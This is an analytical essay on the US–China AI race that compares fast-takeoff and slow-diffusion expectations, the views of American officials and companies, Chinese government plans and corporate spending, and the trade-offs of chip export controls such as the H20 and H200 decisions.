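Suppose the American lead in models is nine months and AI takes over AI research tomorrow. With the feedback that Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated (β = 0.39), American software would be about 2.7 times as good as Chinese software at the start and eight times as good a year later. If AI instead takes ten years to change how ordinary organisations work, the nine-month lead is less than 8 percent of that time.

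| Latest reading | If takeoff is short and decisive | If AI spreads over decades |
|---|---|---|
| American models nine months ahead | Could become an eightfold software lead within a year | A small part of the time needed to adapt |
| Seven times as much American compute | More automated researchers and larger experiments | Useful mainly where chips are too scarce to serve users |
| Nearly nine times as many new robots in China | Too slow to affect the outcome | More factories ready to use AI |
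| Over eight times as much new generating capacity in China | Matters if power limits the largest projects | Room for industry and data centres to grow |
| Who is ahead? | The US | China, at least in manufacturing |

China's advantage in the right-hand column comes from its size, since the two countries install robots at a similar rate per worker. Total output is the right measure for estimating how many ships or drones a country could build. Someone interested in living standards would use output per worker and might see no Chinese lead.

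Which country is ahead in diffusion also depends on which industries gain most from AI. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide the technology into eight layers. They rate China as leading or dominant in raw materials, energy and connected devices, and a group they call the G7+ as dominant in chips, cloud services and digital applications. If the largest gains come in offices, where people use AI through cloud software, someone who expects slow diffusion could still judge the US to be ahead. But the G7+ includes American allies, so the US can rely on the group's strengths only while those allies cooperate.

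Not everyone agrees that the US has a clear lead, even at the frontier. Goujon and her colleagues rated US and Chinese models at parity in August, three months before Wang called the American lead undisputed. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described the gap as "narrow and fragile" in September (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). These assessments differ partly because of timing, since Kimi K3 was only weeks old in August and the new restrictions on Chinese access to chips came later.

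JPMorganChase argued in June 2026 for tracking indicators of where the competition is heading, rather than snapshots of current capability. For someone who expects a decisive advantage, a useful indicator would be whether a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview in early 2027 without foreign chips or distillation, because a match would show that China can keep up on its own. For someone who expects slow diffusion, a useful indicator would be a repeated survey of firms in both countries, using the same questions about how much of their work involves AI.

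## Where American strategists, officials and companies stand

Few people hold all four beliefs in the dominance argument (that AGI is coming soon, that takeoff will be short, that a lead will bring power, and that this power will last), and few reject all four, although commentators often sort Americans into China hawks and doves. Jensen Huang says AGI already exists, yet he wants to sell chips to China. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2022 chip controls, says the case for them doesn't depend on AGI.

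### How soon and how fast

Three days before leaving office in January 2025, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned reporters by phone that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) adds that senior Biden officials brought up China in every background conversation and described their policies as ways to stop it from getting ahead. This reporting suggests that the officials feared a Chinese lead in AGI, and writers have since cited it as evidence, but the officials are anonymous and the article mostly refers to AI in general. Sullivan did take AGI seriously enough to plan for it. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes a 2022 exercise, the results of which are classified, in which he had officials work through possible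 outcomes of an AI arms race, from trade wars to real wars and perhaps AGI.

Tarun Chhabra, who worked for Biden's National Security Council and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, is more definite about timing. He told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that companies would build "powerful AI" during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Anthropic uses this term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Two months earlier, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he had said that China has the engineers, power and capital it needs and lacks only the hardware, "for this window". His argument depends heavily on the date, because if such systems were 20 years away, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and a lead secured now might disappear before it was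 most useful.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, took the opposite view in 2025. Transformer quotes him calling imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He wrote this soon after GPT-5 disappointed many people. But one disappointing model could not prove that AGI was not imminent, and AI has since taken over much more of the research at leading laboratories.

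David Sacks argued in August 2025 against the idea of a rapid takeoff, saying it would have let one model improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were clustering at similar levels. That was a fair description of the models then on the market, but a poor test of the theory because AI was not yet doing much research without close supervision.

### Anthropic's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would build AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. They would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a military with superior AI. Amodei hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991",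 in which democracies kept the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible versions of the year 2028. It advocates a US lead over China and says that if the US and its allies act quickly, they may be able to secure models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. It predicts that the feedback loop behind a short takeoff will turn a lead in chips into a growing lead in algorithms.

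| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, action against distillation | Loopholes remain or controls loosen |
| Chinese models | 12–24 months behind, and the gap is growing | A few months behind |
| Adoption | Rapid in the US and other democracies | Faster in China, including its armed forces |
| Foreign markets | Most of the world economy runs on American AI | Huawei and Alibaba do well in cheaper markets |
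| Security | The American lead deters aggression | Democracies have no AI advantage over China |

In the second scenario, China gains power by using slightly worse models more widely and selling them more cheaply, much as Jeffrey Ding's theory would predict. (Anthropic's introduction to the paper also mentions China overtaking America, but in the detailed scenario China stays a few months behind.) The paper therefore lists four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition.

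Anthropic still considers intelligence the most important of the four, partly because it thinks a government could put a new military capability into use in "weeks, not years". That speed is more plausible for hacking than for weapons that factories must build, and the slow American approval of models for classified work is evidence against it.

The two scenarios can't show how much difference policy makes, because policy and results change together. Neither scenario has the US tightening controls and China catching up anyway with its own chips, or the US relaxing them and staying far ahead. Anthropic gives a reason to think the first combination unlikely, citing an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But a production forecast is little help in judging how far better algorithms, or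 chips rented abroad, could make up the difference.

Anthropic has become more cautious about whether a lead would last. In the paper, it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", which is far from permanent US dominance. But it also says that an advantage in compute can grow into "a durable lead in AI itself", so it has softened the fourth belief without abandoning it. Even in scenario one, China gets similar capabilities by 2029 or 2030. Such a lead could give the US great bargaining power, but it falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

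Amodei has used stronger language in public, comparing the sale of Nvidia's H200 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). The comparison exaggerates what a buyer gets, because chips, unlike a bomb, are not dangerous on delivery and are useful only in large numbers and with good models to run on them.

### Wanting a lead without expecting decisive advantage

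Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, wanted the toughest possible chip controls but didn't base the case for them on AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that officials justified the 2022 controls by pointing to other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Someone who thought AGI was impossible could accept that argument. Buchanan expects rapid progress and sees early evidence of recursive self-improvement, but says he would "never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence".

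Buchanan thinks a lead in compute gives the US time, but is worth nothing if the government doesn't use that time. Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, he says, but Germany worked out how to use it to conquer much of Europe in the Second. He fears the same could happen with American AI. He and Chhabra both divide the competition into the frontier, diffusion abroad and adoption at home, although by adoption Buchanan mainly means use by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Chhabra warned senators that the US could take an early lead on models and still lose "the marathon for durable strategic advantage".

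Sullivan also opposes H200 sales for two reasons. He says the shortage of chips is China's main constraint at the frontier and also keeps Chinese companies from serving their models abroad. With American chips, Tencent and Alibaba could build data centres around the world and run Chinese models in them. He therefore thinks the sales fail even by the standard of Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology.

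Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from the same goal. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. His disagreement with Sullivan depends on which part of the technology gives a country influence. Each chip sale would make China more dependent if influence comes from chips, but American companies would be equipping their competitors if it comes from models and cloud services. Sacks's view also requires China to remain dependent, which is doubtful because its leaders have long said they want to replace American chips. Sullivan points out that they said so well before the controls began.

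Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, expects neither country to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the two countries lead in different areas. The US would lead in the most advanced models and in compute, of which he says American companies control about 70 percent and Chinese companies about 10 percent. China could lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and in applying AI to robots, vehicles and factories. An advantage in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

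Kahl rejects the idea of a single finish line, but he still doesn't support chip sales. He warns that H200s could make a divided outcome more likely by helping Chinese companies where they already compete well. His forecast would be wrong, however, if AI learned to do most of its own research, because a frontier lead might then carry over quite quickly into robotics and manufacturing. The essay's evidence comes from a period when AI wasn't yet doing most of its own research.

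In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (July 2025), Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including separate ones to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Jim Mitre also told the Senate that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon". The two positions are compatible, since a government can prepare for a sudden breakthrough without basing its whole strategy on one.

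Kyle Chan, quoted in Transformer, likewise thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. Dan Wang accepts that AI will be very important and rejects only the third and fourth beliefs. "I am a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage," he writes in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. He wants the US to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI.

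Other critics would abandon the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that it is not worth running. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says that no single threshold confers a decisive advantage, and recommends narrow controls aimed at particular dangers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin argues that the idea of a fast takeoff has too much influence on American policy, because breakthroughs require real-world experiments that take time.

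The table compares six of these positions. Several people have said little about some of the beliefs their policies may depend on.

| | AGI soon | Short takeoff | Power from a lead | Lasting power | Advanced chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by about 2028 | Expects acceleration | Yes | Possible, but the contest continues | Against |
| Sullivan | Takes it seriously | Unclear | Yes, at the frontier and in markets | Unclear | Against |
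| Buchanan | Rapid progress, no date | Sees early signs | Only if the government uses AI well | No, a lead buys time | Against |
| Kahl | Unclear | Unclear | In some areas | No single winner | Against H200 sales |
| Sacks | Unclear | No | Through market share | Unclear | In favour |
| Huang | Already here | No | No one decisive moment | Unclear | In favour |

### Changes of mind

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has shifted his emphasis towards AI adoption. In 2021 he chaired a national commission that recommended keeping China two generations behind in chipmaking. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that one state could gain a strategic monopoly. That August, in an essay for the New York Times, he and the researcher Selina Xu wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would come, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it could leave the US behind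 China in using existing AI. Schmidt didn't withdraw his earlier warning. He could consistently believe both that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in one country's hands and that the US should stop planning as if it were certain to arrive soon.

The Treasury and the National Security Council took control of chip policy in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had long talked about protecting the American lead, as in a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). In the autumn he began criticizing the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping Chinese firms obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. The Commerce Department denied this. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick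 under the bus* that Bessent then said on television that four other departments and agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months.

Soon afterwards, Commerce issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. If Bessent's account is right, the officials' influence changed more than their beliefs did. But he gave that account during a scandal, when he had a strong motive to blame a rival.

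Bessent's turn to tighter controls also had limits. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) quotes him as saying that Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". The H200 is an improved H100, and by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Yet a week after criticizing Lutnick, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports to China*, 2026). He has also described the main danger as another country setting the global standard for AI, a concern that, like his position on chips, doesn't require a belief in AGI or a short takeoff.

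### Commercial interest

AI companies and chip sellers accuse each other of presenting business interests as national security concerns, and both have a lot of money at stake. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to oppose regulation and to ask for energy and copyrighted data. They think the real race to AGI is between those companies.

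There is good evidence that companies use the race as a sales argument. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund soon after predicting a race for superintelligence, and it now manages over $1.5 billion. But someone who believed the forecast might well do the same, so the fund is weak evidence of insincerity.

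Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its products. In the Chinese commentary *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* ("Behind the Nvidia hearing, the Anthropic faction's five-year hunt"), Sleepy (2026) traces connections between officials and donors, and accuses a network around the company of organising nearly every restriction on Nvidia since 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, for instance, invested in Anthropic, and his foundation gave nearly $100 million to the Georgetown University centre where several designers of the 2022 controls had worked. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, and Buchanan advises it. The company also gave $40 million to a political group whose Republican branch spent over $260,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who proposed locking chip restrictions in place for 30 months.

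Many of these connections are real, but the dates don't suggest that Anthropic bought the beliefs. Buchanan was already arguing in 2020 that compute mattered most, a year before Anthropic announced its first major funding round. Ricketts introduced his bill in December 2025, and the group spent its money on his 2026 campaign, which looks more like rewarding an ally than changing his mind. The foundation's money is harder to dismiss because it helped determine which researchers had the time and standing to influence policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds some of the critics. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article.

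Nvidia's interest is more direct. In the licence applications that Congress examined, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, which would bring in about $100 billion at around $30,000 each. Nvidia also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Sullivan suspects that the company wants the Chinese market partly because Google and Amazon now make competing chips. He adds that Nvidia predicted large losses from the 2022 controls when it was worth less than $400 billion, and that its value then rose into the trillions. So the company prospered under the controls, though it might have earned more without them.

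Further accusations followed when Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China. Sacks called his removal a win for Anthropic's allies, and Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) described it as a gift to China hawks and rival AI companies. Neither accusation comes with evidence that Anthropic caused the scandal, as opposed to benefiting from it. Huang was back in charge by 24 November. Olson's *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (2026) attributed his return to his loyalty to Trump.

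Positions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, and gave up that revenue. Amodei also condemned Nvidia's H200 sales two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These choices make short-term profit a weaker explanation for his beliefs, although restricting China could still help Anthropic in the long run. Companies with similar interests also disagree. Microsoft stood to gain from American leadership in models because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Semafor reported in March 2025 that Microsoft opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, while Anthropic wanted stronger controls. It is harder to find a case of Nvidia defending a belief about AI that would cost it sales.

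## What China's government and companies are trying to achieve

American strategists want a frontier lead partly to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage first. If China isn't trying to gain one, the lead protects the US against a smaller threat than they think, and American pressure might persuade China to start trying. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down to keep AI under control, it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who used this argument to defend an American strategy to him had just admitted that they weren't China experts.

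Whether pressure could backfire depends on how committed China already is. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China launches a crash programme to build superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance that such a programme would beat the American one. The risk that China wins this way is 6 percent. Tighter restrictions that halve the programme's chance of success cut the risk to 3 percent. But if they also alarm Beijing enough to raise the chance of a crash programme to 50 percent, the risk rises to 7.5 percent. If the chance of a crash programme was already 60 percent, the risk would start at 18 percent, and the restrictions would cut it to 15 percent or less even if they made the programme certain. This is why an American who thinks China is already racing will worry much less about provoking it.

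### What the official plans ask for

In the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council (2025), the executive branch of China's central government, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also wants China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035, but none of these targets concerns AGI.

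The 90 percent target applies to devices and agents, although *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The devices include AI smartphones, connected cars and smart home equipment. The State Council didn't explain how it would calculate the rate. China could get much of the way to the target as people replace their phones, without reorganising any factories.

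In the initiative, the State Council also calls for companies to build AI into their organisation and business processes, for AI education at every level, and for national bases where industries can test applications. It encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Much of this resembles what Jeffrey Ding calls skill infrastructure. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up for factories translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls for 1,000 benchmark companies that others can learn from.

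The initiative also supports work at the frontier, including new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, but it gives no numerical targets for them.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, devotes half a sentence to general AI. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, the planners add that China will explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with many uses. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* interprets it as AGI. A commenter replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and cited an argument that it means general-purpose AI.

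Even if the planners did mean AGI, "explore" is a weak verb by the document's own standards. They promise extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in computer chips, machine tools and basic software, but feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that a race to AGI would need. They also mention building a "brain-inspired" general intelligence system, but in a list of neuroscience projects. A published plan would probably not reveal a secret programme, so the plan is better evidence of what ministries and provinces are working towards than of everything the leadership wants.

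### What the companies say and spend

China's leading AI companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that he puts AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), which cites the state-owned outlet Yicai. Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly said the same before the company's first funding round, which he led and which left him in control.

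Liang also told investors that DeepSeek will probably keep publishing its most advanced models. That is hard to reconcile with seeking a decisive advantage for China, since American companies could download them on the day of release. For now, he seems to believe that AGI is achievable, but not that whoever builds it first should keep it to themselves. He could change his mind if a model became valuable or dangerous enough.

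Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist, who called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they may accept the first of the four beliefs in the dominance argument while doubting the ones that would make a race seem necessary. But a model that really did train itself would bring Zhipu much closer to a short takeoff, regardless of what its staff expected.

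Alibaba has the most money of the three. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's first goal, and announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The company had spent half of that by the middle of 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. At a conference in September 2026, Wu predicted that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. The company now aims to have over 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs puts its current capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts, so Alibaba would have to add more than 2 gigawatts a year.

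Most of this capacity could go to serving customers rather than developing AGI. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60 percent from a year earlier. Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, an article on the company's results, attributes the rise to new computing capacity, more expensive components and extra processors for running agents. Cloud revenue grew 53 percent, with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms as well as AI laboratories. The division that develops Alibaba's models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because its chatbot is expensive to run. The spending alone is weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a company that expected AI to spread through the economy as electricity did might invest in much the same way.

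### Whether the state is concentrating computing power

State investors have bought into DeepSeek. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined the first round, which raised $7 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). In July the company was seeking at least another 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion). By October it had raised nearly $16 billion more, with money from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

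If DeepSeek spent half of the October money on chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it could pay for 200,000 to 270,000 of them, but it would have difficulty finding that many good ones to buy. Liang calls computing power the company's biggest constraint and says the main gap with the US is in resources rather than know-how. He plans to build large clusters but would rather buy chips at a reasonable price than design his own.

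The government is also taking more control over where companies build data centres. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees this as a first step towards cheaper models. Cities have their own plans. Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026, according to Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*. If the city measures this at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, it equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is less than a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI used to train Astra.

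None of this amounts to the centralisation that Barath Harithas of CSIS considers decisive, in which the state pools enough chips for one developer to match the American leaders. State funds own part of DeepSeek, but Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu still compete with it for chips and staff. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the US and a changing group of dozens of laboratories in China. The manufacturing initiative calls for two or three companies to dominate their "ecosystems", but it concerns industrial AI. It would be a clearer sign of a race if the state ordered cloud companies to hand over their chips, or if Chinese developers suddenly stopped publishing their best models.

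### Choice, scarcity or concealment

Osaji thinks China has chosen diffusion. On this reading, Beijing has recognised that the country with the best model may not be the dominant AI power, so it promotes cheap models that anyone can download and that other countries will adopt. VandeHei adds domestic reasons. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which makes robots attractive, and the Communist Party prefers AI it can monitor and steer.

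History gives this reading some support. In 2015, seven years before the US restricted AI chip exports to China, the State Council launched Internet Plus, a similar campaign to bring the internet into manufacturing, farming, finance and government. The Chinese government evidently favors adoption campaigns whether or not chips are scarce.

The precedent explains less about what the companies do. They may concentrate on cheap, efficient models because they can't train the largest ones, and Liang's remarks suggest that he would train larger ones if he could. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. If a shortage of chips is the main reason, China's priorities could change within a few years as it makes more of its own, and it would be a mistake for Americans to rely on them staying the same.

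Alibaba's November results call provided evidence about how long the scarcity might last. Wu said that domestic computing power was developing faster than the company had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. But he also warned that changes in computing policy around the world might force Alibaba to cut its long-term targets, and that new export controls would affect its products in 2027. Both can be true because Chinese chips can become more plentiful while foreign data centres become harder to use. If Chinese companies use most of the extra chips to serve customers, adoption was probably a real preference, whereas much larger training runs would suggest that they had been waiting for the hardware.

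Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely, so we need not choose between these two explanations. This is probably right as an account of policy, since the AI+ Initiative covers both. Doing both is harder in practice while training and everyday use compete for scarce chips. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, likewise finds that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, but also finds "a lot of hype" in Beijing's plans.

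Some Americans suspect that China is racing in secret. Published documents can't rule this out, and a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason to talk publicly about using AI in smartphones and farming instead. But a large secret project would need hundreds of thousands of good chips, which would have to come from the same limited supply that DeepSeek and Alibaba complain about. A smaller project, such as building hacking tools from an existing model, would be much easier to hide.

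### Reactions in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos seems to have alarmed Chinese officials more than earlier American models did. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that they promote open AI abroad but privately fear the US could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. A government with this fear might build a rival model, or it might just repair its software faster. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system. VandeHei concludes that the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime. That would be a reason to control AI tightly at home, but it doesn't by itself imply a race to superintelligence.

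Some Chinese scholars describe a race with a decisive end. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus called AI competition with the US a "knockout game", as Laura Zhou (2026) reported in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*. He wants the government to move basic AI research from state universities to leading technology companies because he thinks bureaucratic targets at the universities stifle creativity. His article is good evidence that ideas like those of American hawks circulate in China. But he was asking for a large change in policy, which suggests he didn't think the government's existing approach suited a knockout contest.

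*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned on 16 November that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the starkest such warning to appear in so official a publication. Some Chinese readers interpret the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express only the journal's own view. It also doesn't call for slowing AI development. Officials who came to believe in an intelligence explosion would have a new reason to fear both losing control of AI and the US reaching that point first.

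Rendall and his co-authors think the second fear could start a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they want the US to avoid provoking it. They point out that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that the US was already racing, even if American officials said their aims were defensive.

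China may also be suspicious of American offers of restraint. When Americans argued in September about whether to slow AI, Chinese experts said that both sides of the debate wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relayed their comments from the *Global Times*. Both are state outlets, so the comments show what message Beijing was willing to spread but are weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe.

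The two presidents have nevertheless begun to discuss AI. After they met in Washington in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, though Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government announced anything that would limit the training of more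 powerful models, so the meetings did little to test the claim that China won't slow down.

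## Chip controls on China under fast and slow expectations

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek calls computing power his company's biggest constraint, and American export controls are one reason for the shortage. Denying American chips to China reduces its computing power immediately, but may also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that Washington can't influence. Which effect matters more depends largely on when AI will most change the balance of power.

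### The trade-off over time

To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose Chinese-made chips now give China 10 units of computing power. If the US allows sales, American chips add another 20 units, which grow by 20 percent a year, while the Chinese-made supply grows by 40 percent a year because domestic chipmakers have to compete with Nvidia. If the US allows no sales, China has only its own 10 units, but they grow by 60 percent a year because its chipmakers have the home market to themselves.

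| Year | China's compute with American sales | China's compute without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 | 26 |
| 4 | 80 | 66 |
| 5 | 104 | 105 |
| 6 | 135 | 168 |
| 8 | 234 | 430 |

In this example, denial leaves China with about half as much compute in year 2 but nearly twice as much in year 8. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in year 2 would choose denial, because extra compute would give China more automated researchers and more experiments just as the leader was pulling away. The Chinese chip industry of year 8 would come too late to matter. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025, when it wrote that "the strategic window for export controls is now—not later". It estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage.

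Someone who expects AI to spread over decades cares more about year 8 and later, but that alone doesn't justify sales. If denying China American chips raised the growth of Chinese chipmaking only from 40 to 45 percent, China would have less compute than it would with sales for about ten years. If denial didn't affect that growth, China would always have less. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so much of the growth would probably happen anyway. With a long horizon, the decision therefore depends on whether sales slow Chinese chipmakers down and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If they don't, the US gives up part of its lead in compute in exchange for revenue alone.

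### From the 2022 controls to the H200

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had said the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, abandoning an older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan's aim would suit someone who expected a short takeoff, but a person could accept his aim or BIS's reasons without expecting one.

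Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the controls. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict enforcement, wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia said the government's stated reason was that the chips might be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". IFP thought this had already happened, because Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model.

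The administration reversed its decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and linked the sales to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The reason given in April fits a concern about the frontier, while Lutnick's argument was about long-term dependence. Expectations about takeoff had hardly changed in three months, so the trade talks explain the reversal better than a change of belief does. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

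In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed case-by-case approval of the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" as a reason for the change. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

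The rule also sets conditions on each sale:

- Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

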